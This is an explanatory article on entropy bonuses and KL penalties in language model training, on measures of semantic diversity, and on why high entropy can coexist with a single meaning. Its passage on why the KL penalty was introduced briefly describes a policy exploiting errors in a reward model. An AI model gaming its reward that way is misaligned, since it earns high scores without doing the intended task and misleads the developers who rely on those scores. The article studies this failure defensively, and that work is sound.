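# What Entropy and KL Penalties Guarantee About Meaningful Output Diversity

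## Rewards, entropy bonuses and KL penalties in language model training

Entropy bonuses and KL penalties are terms that developers add to the objective when they train a language model with rewards. An entropy bonus raises the objective when the model's choices stay random. A KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, lowers the objective when the model moves away from an earlier version of itself. Both come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act in ways that earn more numerical reward. Both are calculated over tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces, and neither takes the text's meaning into account. Developers still often rely on them to keep a model's answers varied.

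### Policies and rewards

A token is a word, word fragment or punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the tokens produced so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Sampling means drawing one token from those probabilities, appending it and repeating until a token that marks the end is drawn. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this as a decision process in which the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. The policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a policy is also a distribution over complete outputs y for each prompt x, written π(y|x).

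Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of existing text. In supervised fine-tuning, they then train it on example answers by raising the probability of each token given the tokens before it. After that, they use rewards in one of two main ways.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. The policy, which is the language model being trained, then samples new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A language model can also compare the answers in place of people. For the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI assembled 66,000 pairs that an existing model had judged.

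Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing the final number with a known answer or running a program against tests. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, using an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy produced 16 outputs for each question. GRPO calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of the 16 outputs earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the correct ones get an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training then makes the correct outputs more likely and the others less likely. Two correct solutions get the same advantage whether or not they use the same method, so the reward does not favor keeping both methods.

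### Entropy and KL divergence

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain a random draw is. For a distribution p over outcomes i,

H(p) = −Σᵢ p(i) ln p(i).

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one bit equals ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The entropy is 0.5 ln 2 + 0.25 ln 4 + 0.25 ln 4 ≈ 1.04 nats. The maximum for three answers is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats, when all are equally likely. If training changes the probabilities to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, entropy falls to about 0.11 nats.

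KL divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ p(i) ln( p(i) / q(i) ).

The KL divergence KL(p ‖ q) is the average of log(p/q), weighted by p. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. The order of the arguments matters because the first one supplies the weights. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) use the standard names, in which forward KL puts the target first and the model being trained second, and reverse KL swaps them. Supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL, with the example answers as the target. The usual KL penalty is a reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π₀), where π is the policy being trained and π₀ is the reference policy, typically the model before the reward stage.

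The two directions of KL can differ greatly for the three answers. Let π₀ be (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and π be (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). The reverse KL is 0.98 ln 1.96 + 0.02 ln 0.04 ≈ 0.60 nats, and the forward KL is about 1.27. If π puts everything on the first answer, the reverse KL rises only to ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the forward KL becomes infinite because π can no longer produce two answers that have probability 0.25 each under π₀. Reverse KL gives those lost answers almost no weight. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly calls reverse KL mode-seeking, because it allows concentration on a few likely outputs, and forward KL mode-covering.

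### From single tokens to whole outputs

Training code works one token at a time, so two kinds of entropy need separate names. Token entropy is the policy's average uncertainty about its next token. Sequence entropy is its uncertainty about the entire output for a prompt. An exact identity links them. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so ln π(y|x) equals the sum of the log-probabilities of the individual tokens. Write sₜ for the prompt together with the tokens before position t. Averaging over outputs drawn from π gives

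H(π(·|x)) = E[ Σₜ H(π(·|sₜ)) ]

KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x)) = E[ Σₜ KL(π(·|sₜ) ‖ π₀(·|sₜ)) ].

Suppose a policy's first token is A or B with equal probability, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. The second token is certain after A but has four equally likely values after B, an entropy of 1.39 nats. The expected sum of the per-token entropies is 0.69 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.39 ≈ 1.39 nats, the same as the entropy computed directly over the five possible outputs. Both identities require prefixes drawn from π, the first argument of the KL.

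Training logs usually show averages per token rather than totals for the whole sequence. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) divides the summed token entropies by the length of the response. Before reinforcement learning, the paper's model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged 0.3657 nats per token on responses to 1,000 training prompts, and at that rate a 1,000-token answer carries about 366 nats. Averaging makes KL figures smaller too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a median KL of 0.00022 nats per token between the copy of the model that generated the training samples and the copy under training, which would add up to 2.2 nats over 10,000 tokens. Length also affects comparisons over time. If a policy goes from 0.3 nats per token over 1,000 tokens to 0.1 over 3,000, its entropy per token falls by two thirds but its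 sequence entropy stays at 300 nats.

No one can sum over every possible output, so developers estimate the sequence KL from samples. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the simplest estimator, which adds up ln π − ln π₀ over the tokens the policy sampled. Many open-source programs use another estimator, k3, which varies less when the two policies are close. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the coding company Cursor went back to the plain log-ratio because the variance of k3 grows drastically as the policies move apart. A reported KL value therefore depends on the estimator as well as on the policies.

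### The regularised objective

With both terms in place, training maximises, averaged over prompts,

J(π) = E[R(x, y)] + α H(π(·|x)) − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x)),

where R is the reward, y is an output drawn from π, and the coefficients α and β set the strength of the entropy bonus and the KL penalty. Many recipes set one of the two to zero. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) writes out a version of GRPO with both, computed token by token at the contexts that appear in the sampled responses.

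The terms overlap. Expanding the logarithm in the KL gives

−β KL(π ‖ π₀) = β H(π) + β E[ln π₀(y|x)],

so a KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus of weight β, alongside a second part that favours outputs the reference policy finds likely. In the three-answer example the KL of 0.60 nats is 0.71 (the average surprise of π's answers under π₀) minus 0.11 (the entropy of π). If the reference is uniform, the second part is constant and only the entropy bonus remains. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to treat entropy-regularised learning as a special case of KL-regularised learning. For a language model the reference is far from uniform, and the second part pulls towards whatever the earlier model already preferred.

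The entropy bonus and the KL penalty originally had different purposes. Researchers introduced the entropy bonus to encourage exploration; *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* traces it to work by Williams and Peng in 1991 and by Mnih and colleagues in 2016. A policy learns only from the outputs it samples. If an early success drives the probability of every alternative towards zero, the policy stops sampling those alternatives and can't learn that one of them was better. The entropy bonus delays this by rewarding randomness.

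The KL penalty came into language model training with RLHF, and *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) credits the objective to Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and Ouyang and colleagues (2022). A reward model approximates human judgement imperfectly, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that a policy trained only to maximise its score may exploit its errors. The penalty favours outputs that are also probable under the reference policy, which are more likely to be coherent and to resemble the answers used to fit the reward model. DeepSeek-AI confined preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, because longer training on them could lead the policy to exploit the reward model.

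### What current recipes keep

Training reports from 2025 and 2026 show no settled practice, though the KL penalty is now used less where an automatic check supplies the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* kept it with a coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so the penalty restrained movement within each of 26 stretches but did not directly limit the total distance from the starting model. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek was adjusting the penalty by domain. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the KL term in its stated objective but reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in domains such as mathematics.

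Others omit the KL penalty altogether. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained five specialist versions of its largest model without one. Two of them, for knowledge work and for search, had an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.0005. Entropy collapsed in the team's smallest model when mathematics training started from a late checkpoint, and the team fixed this by alternating mathematics with coding. Limited memory can also be a reason to omit the KL penalty, which requires a second model in memory to score every token. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without the penalty because its two graphics processors had room for only one model.

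Cursor's Composer 2, a coding model, retains a KL term, and the case for keeping one is partly theoretical. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that some RLVR methods omit the penalty to allow larger shifts in the policy, while other work finds that a well-designed penalty helps both reasoning and stability. It adds that the optimum can be degenerate without the penalty. If a checker gives a reward of 1 for any correct answer, a policy that always repeats one correct answer gets the same reward as a policy that spreads its outputs over a hundred correct answers. The KL term breaks the tie by setting a specific target distribution, the policy that would maximise the objective exactly.

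Some of these reports use KL divergence for purposes other than anchoring a model to an older one. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes small models trained from scratch, with a KL term towards the policy that had just generated the samples. Without this term, GRPO's error rose during training when reward came only at the end of an output. This is evidence that KL stabilises individual updates, but it has little bearing on whether an anchor to an older model preserves anything. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) makes reverse KL the main objective of a whole stage. After training specialists with GRPO, DeepSeek-AI merged more than ten of them into one model by minimising its reverse KL to each. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) follows the same sequence of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation. Keeping the merged model close to the specialists does not restore any variety they lost before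 distillation.

### The expectation of diversity

Many developers now expect entropy bonuses and KL penalties to preserve diversity, as well as to encourage exploration and protect against a flawed reward. The K2 Team says it added its entropy bonus "to prevent mode collapse", the narrowing of a model's output to a few patterns. Taricco writes that a KL penalty can slow entropy collapse by discouraging large moves away from the reference policy, but that a policy can stay close to its reference and still lose diversity in particular regions.

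Experiments give this expectation some support. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with no KL penalty and four settings of the entropy coefficient. Entropy collapsed with no bonus, and collapsed further with a coefficient of −0.001. A coefficient of 0.001 eased the collapse, and 0.002 made entropy rise steadily late in training. They also measured the n-gram diversity of the model's answers to competition problems, which is based on how many different short runs of words appear. This diversity rose and fell with entropy, with an average correlation of 0.87 across the four runs. Because the researchers set the coefficient themselves, the result is stronger evidence of a link than two trends that happened to coincide.

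N-gram diversity measures differences in wording, so a model that writes the same solution in many different phrasings scores well on it. Taricco warns that high token entropy can likewise accompany low semantic diversity when the variations are superficial. Testing whether answers differ in substance first requires a rule for sorting outputs into meaning classes, which are sets of outputs that count as having the same meaning or function.

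## What counts as a different meaning, and how diversity is measured

A rule for sorting outputs into meaning classes must place every possible output in exactly one class. Such a rule defines an equivalence relation, which means that every output is equivalent to itself, equivalence holds in both directions, and if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Ordinary similarity fails the last condition. For example, if towns within 100 km of each other count as close, a chain of close pairs can stretch from Lisbon to Warsaw, which are far apart. Any way of sorting these towns into separate groups must therefore split some close pairs or put some distant towns together.

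Given a rule, the probability of a meaning class c is the sum of the probabilities of the outputs in it:

p(c|x) = Σ π(y|x), summed over all outputs y in c.

Suppose an assistant, asked for a holiday destination, recommends ten places equally often. If answers that recommend the same place are put in the same class, there are ten classes with probability 0.1 each, however many wordings each class contains. Grouping answers by continent would give fewer classes, and grouping them by both place and month of travel would give more.

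### Why the rule depends on the purpose

"The new tax is unfair" and "That tax treats people unjustly" express the same opinion in different words. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) puts them in the same class because each follows logically from the other, a test called bidirectional entailment. The paper applies this test in the context of the prompt, so "Paris", which asserts nothing alone, is equivalent to "The capital of France is Paris" when both answer a question about France's capital. A speechwriter choosing between the two sentences about the tax would need a finer rule.

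Two mathematical proofs can reach the same result by different methods. Induction shows that the first n odd numbers add up to n², and so does a drawing of dots in a growing square. A rule based on the result puts both proofs in one class. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) would separate them, because it groups correct solutions by core strategy. For programs, by contrast, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats two programs as equivalent if they return the same outputs on a fixed set of test inputs. Two sorting programs with different algorithms therefore count as one, as do two programs that differ only on inputs outside the test set.

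For open-ended requests, *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two outputs as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, and as functionally equivalent otherwise. Under this rule, two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent. Different names do count as different outputs when the name is the whole answer, as in the benchmark's prompt asking for a name for a grey filly.

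A strict rule can also split answers that a user would treat as the same. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked a model when a television service had launched. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the answers fell into two classes and the model appeared uncertain.

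### Measures based on wording and similarity

The oldest common measures don't require meaning classes. The distinct n-gram score is the number of different runs of n consecutive words across all the sampled answers, divided by the total number of such runs. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) averages it over n from 1 to 5. Long texts inevitably repeat common words, which lowers the ratio, so *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that adjusts for length. With either version, the holiday assistant could drop nine of its ten places and still score well by varying its phrasing.

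Embedding distance uses a model such as Sentence-BERT to map each answer to a vector, or list of numbers, so that similar texts point in similar directions. The distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity across all pairs of answers. What counts as similar depends on the embedding model, which may respond to style or topic as well as to the recommendation itself.

Averaging over pairs can also understate a loss of diversity, as Friedman and Dieng (2022) demonstrate on toy data in *The Vendi Score*. If answers fall into m equally common and completely dissimilar groups, two random answers differ with probability 1 − 1/m. Going from ten groups to five therefore lowers the average difference only from 0.9 to 0.8.

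Entailment-based diversity uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. In Kirk and colleagues' version, the score rises with the number of contradictions and falls with the number of entailments. They compared single sentences drawn from the outputs because NLI models are trained on short texts. The measure suits factual claims better than suggestions, since "Lisbon is lovely in May" and "Kyoto is lovely in May" recommend different places without contradicting each other.

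### Measures based on meaning classes

Semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution over meaning classes, −Σ p(c|x) ln p(c|x). For the holiday assistant it is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. To estimate it, Kuhn and colleagues sample several answers to one prompt and group them by meaning. An answer joins an existing class if an NLI model finds that it and a member of that class entail each other, and otherwise starts a new one. They add up the probabilities of the answers in each class and compute the entropy of the totals. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94 nats, and the semantic entropy is 0.33 nats.

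Farquhar and colleagues added a discrete version of semantic entropy that uses the share of sampled answers in each class, so it works without access to the model's probabilities. They wanted to detect confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They scored each method by how often it gave a wrong answer a higher uncertainty than a right one, where 0.5 is chance. Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and ordinary entropy over token sequences averaged 0.691. Much of the variation in wording was evidently unrelated to whether the model was right.

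Small samples make semantic entropy look too low because they miss some classes. Ten samples from the holiday assistant contain 6.5 different places on average, and the discrete estimate averages about 1.77 nats instead of 2.30. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found the same bias in five models on four question sets, using estimates from 100 samples as the reference. One remedy is to estimate the total number of classes, including those missed, with a method ecologists use to count species. If n samples contain k classes, of which f₁ appear only once, the estimated total is kn/(n − f₁). For example, if ten samples contain six places and three of those appear only once, the estimated total is 8.6.

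McCabe and colleagues combined this formula with a second estimate based on entailment probabilities. On biomedical questions, the combination cut the mean squared error of ten-sample estimates from 1.64–2.04, depending on the model, to 0.69–0.83. The uncorrected bias is usually larger for the more diverse model, so before-and-after comparisons tend to underestimate any loss of diversity.

The effective number of meanings is the exponential of semantic entropy, and for the holiday assistant it is 10. If training raises one place to a probability of 0.91 and leaves the other nine at 0.01 each, the effective number falls to about 1.65, although all ten places remain possible. Yu and colleagues apply the same formula to the strategies found among valid correct solutions, then divide the result by its value before training to get the fraction retained. The effective number ignores how different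 the meanings are, so it treats Lisbon and Porto as no more alike than Lisbon and Kyoto.

Friedman and Dieng's Vendi score accounts for degrees of difference. For n answers, it uses an n-by-n table of pairwise similarities, with 1 for identical answers and 0 for completely dissimilar ones. Dividing the table by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues are non-negative and add up to 1, so they can be treated as probabilities. The score is the exponential of their entropy. When all answers are either identical or completely dissimilar, it equals the effective number of classes in the sample. Two answers with similarity 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of 1.38, compared with 1 for two identical answers and 2 for two completely dissimilar ones. The user supplies the similarity function, and one that responds to style will make the score measure stylistic diversity.

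Zhang and colleagues measure diversity with distinct_k, the number of classes of equivalent outputs among k outputs. They labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs as equivalent or different and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The procedure compares each new output with one random member of every existing class and adds it to the first class that matches, or starts a new class if none does. distinct_k ignores how many outputs each class contains, so nine recommendations of Lisbon and one of Kyoto score 2, the same as five of each. The count can also change with the order of the outputs, because the classifier may label A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, but A different from C.

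### What pass@k measures

Research on reasoning often uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, as a sign of diversity. If each sample is correct with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In practice researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of k-sample subsets without a correct answer.

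On a single problem, pass@k depends only on p, so a policy with one method of solution scores the same as a policy with ten if both are right equally often. Averaged over many problems, pass@k can differ between policies with the same pass@1. Suppose one policy is right half the time on every problem, while another is always right on half of the problems and never right on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but pass@64 is almost 1 for the first and still 0.5 for the second. Even so, the first policy might be using only one method, unreliably. Pass@k is of no use for the holiday assistant, since no destination is the correct one.

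### Two small sets of answers

The measures give conflicting results even for sets of four short answers. All four answers in Set A recommend Lisbon: "Go to Lisbon", "Lisbon would be ideal", "Try visiting Lisbon" and "My suggestion is Lisbon". Set B contains "Go to Lisbon", "Go to Porto", "Go to Kyoto" and "Go to Cusco". The last two rows of the table use a similarity of 1 for two answers that name the same city, 0.5 for different cities in one country and 0 otherwise.

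| Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Distinct two-word runs as a share of all such runs | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Number of classes, by city | 1 | 4 |
| Number of classes, by country | 1 | 3 |
| Semantic entropy, by city (nats) | 0 | 1.39 |
| Effective number of meanings, by country | 1 | 2.83 |
| Mean pairwise dissimilarity | 0 | 0.92 |
| Vendi score | 1 | 3.75 |

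Set A is more diverse by both word-based measures and has no diversity by the others. Set B counts as 2.83, 3, 3.75 or 4 destinations, depending on how much Porto adds once Lisbon is counted and on whether the measure accounts for Portugal's double share.

### Diversity within and across prompts

Each of these scores is computed on a set of outputs, which can come from a single prompt or from many. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts. For per-input diversity, they scored each set of 16 and averaged the 500 scores. For across-input diversity, they took one output per prompt and scored those 500 outputs together. RLHF substantially reduced per-input diversity and reduced across-input diversity to a lesser extent.

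An assistant that answers every beach request with Faro and every skiing request with Chamonix varies across inputs but has no per-input diversity of place. If it instead drew from the same ten places for every request, it would have high per-input diversity but ignore what the user wants. Per-input diversity is the more direct test of the entropy bonus and KL penalty because both apply to the output distribution for each prompt.

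When a model simulates many people, pooling their answers can also hide whether the variation is within each person or between people. Ten people with ten fixed favourites produce the same pooled answers as ten identical people who each choose at random from the ten places. To separate the two kinds of variation, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, had models simulate 150 people and name, twice for each person, the colour they associated with a word.

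### Diversity among acceptable answers

Random strings of tokens would score highly on many of these measures, so some researchers count only outputs above a quality threshold. Shypula and colleagues gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each. They counted a program as valid if it ran without error and returned something on every test input. Their measure, effective semantic diversity, is the number of different behaviours among the valid programs, divided by 32. Preference-tuned models scored higher than base models on this measure but lower on embedding diversity.

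If the traveller in the earlier example had asked for a city on the coast, Kyoto and Cusco would fail the threshold, and Set B's score would fall from four out of four to two out of four. However, the thresholded score combines quality with variety. If a model writes 32 programs and only eight are valid, each with a different behaviour, it scores 0.25. If training raises the number of valid programs to 24, with only 12 different behaviours among them, the score rises to 0.375 even though half of the valid programs are now redundant. Reporting the share of valid outputs separately from the diversity among them avoids this ambiguity.

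Stories have no clear threshold of validity, so Shypula and colleagues multiply the dissimilarity of two stories by the quality scores that a language model gives to each. Zhang and colleagues instead model a user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability 0.8. They score each answer by its quality, with later answers counting for less and answers from a class already seen counting for nothing. Among the small models they tested, Llama 3.2 1B produced 6.74 distinct answers out of ten and Gemma 2 2B produced 5.66, but Gemma scored higher on this combined measure, 4.63 to 2.81.

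### Agreement with human judgement

Tevet and Berant's test of the older measures remains the most direct. Crowdworkers wrote five responses to a prompt, varying the content as much as possible, then rephrased one of those responses five times. A good measure of content diversity should score the first set higher. Tevet and Berant collected 200 sets for each of three tasks and calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the type of set. They also had other workers rate the diversity of the sets.

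| Measure | Story endings | Replies to comments | Three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence-BERT distance | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Because there are only two types of set, even a perfect measure without tied scores would reach only about 0.87. Human ratings of story endings came close to that limit. On replies, human raters were not much better than Sentence-BERT, so human judgement is an uneven standard. Quality also affects human ratings of diversity. In pilot tests, people gave low diversity ratings to varied but poor answers, and the researchers had to tell raters to ignore quality.

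Distinct n-grams did much better in a second test, where the researchers varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random token choices are. The correlations were between 0.76 and 0.91, above those of human raters. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes form. Kirk and colleagues later cited this work as showing that all three of their own measures align well with human judgement. That overstates the evidence, since distinct n-grams did poorly on content and Tevet and Berant did not test NLI diversity.

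*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections of 10,000 items, using both simulated vectors and real texts labelled by Wikipedia topic. The tests varied the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, and how far apart the categories were. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three, and graph entropy did best overall. The ranking may not hold for ten answers to one prompt, because the tests used large collections with known categories.

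The accuracy of class-based measures depends on how well the outputs are sorted by meaning. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 outputs by hand and found that their NLI method was right for 92.7% of trivia answers and 95.5% of answers in a conversational question set. McCabe and colleagues ran a harder test, with 100 responses to each of 131 questions that had several acceptable answers. One person sorted the responses by meaning. When the responses to a question differed in meaning, entailment methods agreed with that person on 84% to 85% of pairs of responses, and clustering by embeddings agreed on 66% to 82%, depending on the algorithm and its settings.

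Where the annotator found only one meaning, a language model judging entailment agreed on 80% of pairs and a smaller NLI model agreed on 89%. They labeled the remaining pairs as different in meaning, and these false splits make the evaluated model appear to have some diversity when it has none. Zhang and colleagues report 79% accuracy for their equivalence classifier in the main text and 71% in the appendix. With 100 test pairs, either figure could be off by about eight or nine points.

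Most of this validation concerns answers no longer than a sentence. Farquhar and colleagues note that equivalence is harder to apply to long passages, which may agree on some points and differ on others. For biographies of about 440 characters, they split the text into separate claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and measured the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions. Mathematical solutions can be much longer, running to thousands of tokens. Yu and colleagues' sorting of solutions by strategy passed an independent human audit, but they used a model to judge whether the steps in each solution were valid.

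## Why high entropy can coexist with a single meaning

Once a rule assigns every output to a meaning class, a policy's entropy is exactly the sum of a part for meaning and a part for wording. An entropy bonus rewards this sum. In long text the wording part is usually far larger, so the sum can stay high even after the policy's outputs have all converged on a single meaning.

### Meaning and wording as parts of one total

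Let Y be the policy's output for a prompt and Z the meaning class of that output. Then

H(Y) = H(Z) + E[H(Y|Z)].

The left side is sequence entropy, and H(Z) is semantic entropy. The last term is within-meaning entropy, the uncertainty about wording that remains once the meaning is known, averaged over meanings. The identity follows from writing the entropy of the pair (Y, Z) in two ways, as H(Y) + H(Z|Y) and as H(Z) + H(Y|Z). The output determines its class, so H(Z|Y) is zero. Yu and colleagues note that if a classifier assigns classes partly at random, H(Z|Y) is then nonzero and must be subtracted from the right side.

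In the capital-of-France example from Kuhn and colleagues, entropy is 0.94 nats over strings but 0.33 over meanings, and the difference comes from wording. Answers naming Paris make up 90% of the total, and the choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris" has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so wording contributes 0.9 × 0.69 ≈ 0.62 nats. A companion example replaces "It's Paris" with "Rome" and keeps the same probabilities, so the entropy over strings is still 0.94 nats, but all of it now comes from differences in meaning.

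Two bounds follow from the identity. Semantic entropy can't exceed sequence entropy, so a policy with a sequence entropy of 0.5 nats has at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 effective meanings. Very low sequence entropy is therefore proof of semantic mode collapse, provided the policy had several meanings to begin with. The bound in the other direction is the one that matters for an entropy bonus. If sequence entropy is at least h and within-meaning entropy is at most m, then

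H(Z) ≥ h − m.

This guarantee depends on a cap on how much the wording can vary. If no meaning has more than k phrasings, m is at most ln k, which is small for one-word answers but grows quickly for longer text. Ten places where either of two synonyms would fit give 1,024 phrasings and up to 6.93 nats, three times the entropy of a choice among ten equally likely meanings. Once m reaches h, as it usually does in text of more than a few sentences, the bound falls to zero and a policy that expresses only one meaning satisfies it.

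### The cost of losing nine destinations out of ten

Suppose the holiday assistant writes 100-token answers at 1 nat per token and recommends ten places equally often. Its sequence entropy is 100 nats, of which the choice of place accounts for ln 10 ≈ 2.3 and wording for the other 97.7. If training removes nine of the ten places, a 2.3-nat increase in wording entropy, or 0.023 nats per token, would keep the entropy in the training log at 1.00 nat per token. Even without that increase, the logged entropy would fall only to 0.977 nats per token.

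These figures are realistic for open-ended writing. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) sampled 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts per task from three families of models. When the instruction-tuned versions wrote stories, their sequence entropies averaged 454, 471 and 892 nats, or 0.8 to 1.1 nats per token. The standard errors of those averages, 19 to 39 nats, are many times larger than the 2.3 nats that a choice among ten equally likely plots would add. Wording can vary less in tasks with tightly constrained outputs. On coding problems, one of these models had a sequence entropy of only 16 nats, and a choice among ten equally likely programs would make up about a seventh of that.

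The calculation shows what a given entropy allows. A policy can meet a minimum on total entropy by varying its wording instead of its meaning. An entropy bonus, however, is additive, so varying the place increases it no matter how varied the wording already is. Whether the bonus preserves the ten places depends on which policy maximises the whole objective.

### The optimum favours meanings with more phrasings

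With an entropy bonus and no KL penalty, the objective for one prompt is J(π) = E[R(Y)] + α H(Y). Define a candidate policy

π*(y) = exp(R(y)/α) / W,

where W is the sum of exp(R(y)/α) over all outputs. Substituting the definition of KL divergence gives

J(π) = α ln W − α KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Two outputs with equal rewards get equal probabilities. Now add up the outputs in a meaning class c that has n phrasings, all with reward r:

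p*(c) = n exp(r/α) / W.

The number of phrasings multiplies the probability of the meaning. If meaning A has 1,000 phrasings, meaning B has 10 and all of them earn the same reward, the optimum gives A a probability of 99% and B 1%. A policy that chose the two meanings equally often would score worse, because it has less sequence entropy:

| Entropy in nats | A and B equally often | Optimum: A 99%, B 1% |
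|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Within-meaning | 4.61 | 6.86 |
| Sequence | 5.30 | 6.92 |

In this example, the entropy bonus favours the policy with less variety of meaning. If A and B had the same number of phrasings, the optimum would be an even split between them, so the bonus preserves meanings that have equal reward and equally many phrasings.

A small difference in reward can outweigh a difference in the number of phrasings. To be as probable as A, B needs α ln 100 ≈ 4.6α more reward, which is less than 0.005 when α is 0.001. A preference model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so under RLHF the reward would often determine which meaning is more probable. An automatic checker gives every correct answer the same reward, so the number of phrasings determines how the optimum divides its probability among correct meanings.

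Differences in length make the disparity much larger. At 1 nat per token, ten extra tokens multiply the effective number of phrasings by e^10, or about 22,000. If two recommendations earn the same reward but one takes ten more tokens to explain, the longer one is about 22,000 times as likely under the optimal policy.

Nonsense is also a class, and by far the largest. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about e^1,151 strings of 100 tokens. Suppose e^100 of them are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. With α at 0.001, the correct strings have a combined weight of e^100 × e^1,000 = e^1,100 and the others about e^1,151, so the exact optimum almost never gives a correct answer. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derives a bound on lost reward that includes the same comparison, as α times the logarithm of the ratio of all possible responses to optimal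 ones. Here that term is 1.05, more than the maximum reward. In Shen's synthetic test with 100,000 actions, an entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal but not when five or fewer were.

Real training stops long before this optimum but can move toward it. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a model's probabilities for its first token before and after training with a plain entropy bonus. Before training, meaningful tokens held nearly all the probability. Afterwards, the distribution was almost uniform, and many meaningless tokens were now among the most probable.

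Common training code also departs from the objective above. A baseline in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) averages entropy over tokens, with a coefficient of 0.001. Such code typically raises the entropy of each token in contexts the policy has already sampled, and an early token gets no credit for the varied wording it makes possible later. The effect on meaning then depends on how many different tokens lead to each meaning at a given point in the text.

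### Redundant actions in reinforcement learning

Researchers found this bias in reinforcement learning before they applied entropy bonuses to reasoning models. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) describes a state with three actions, two of which lead to the same next state. Maximizing action entropy gives each action a probability of one third, so the agent reaches one next state twice as often as the other. To reach both equally often, the agent would have to choose the two redundant actions with a combined probability of one half.

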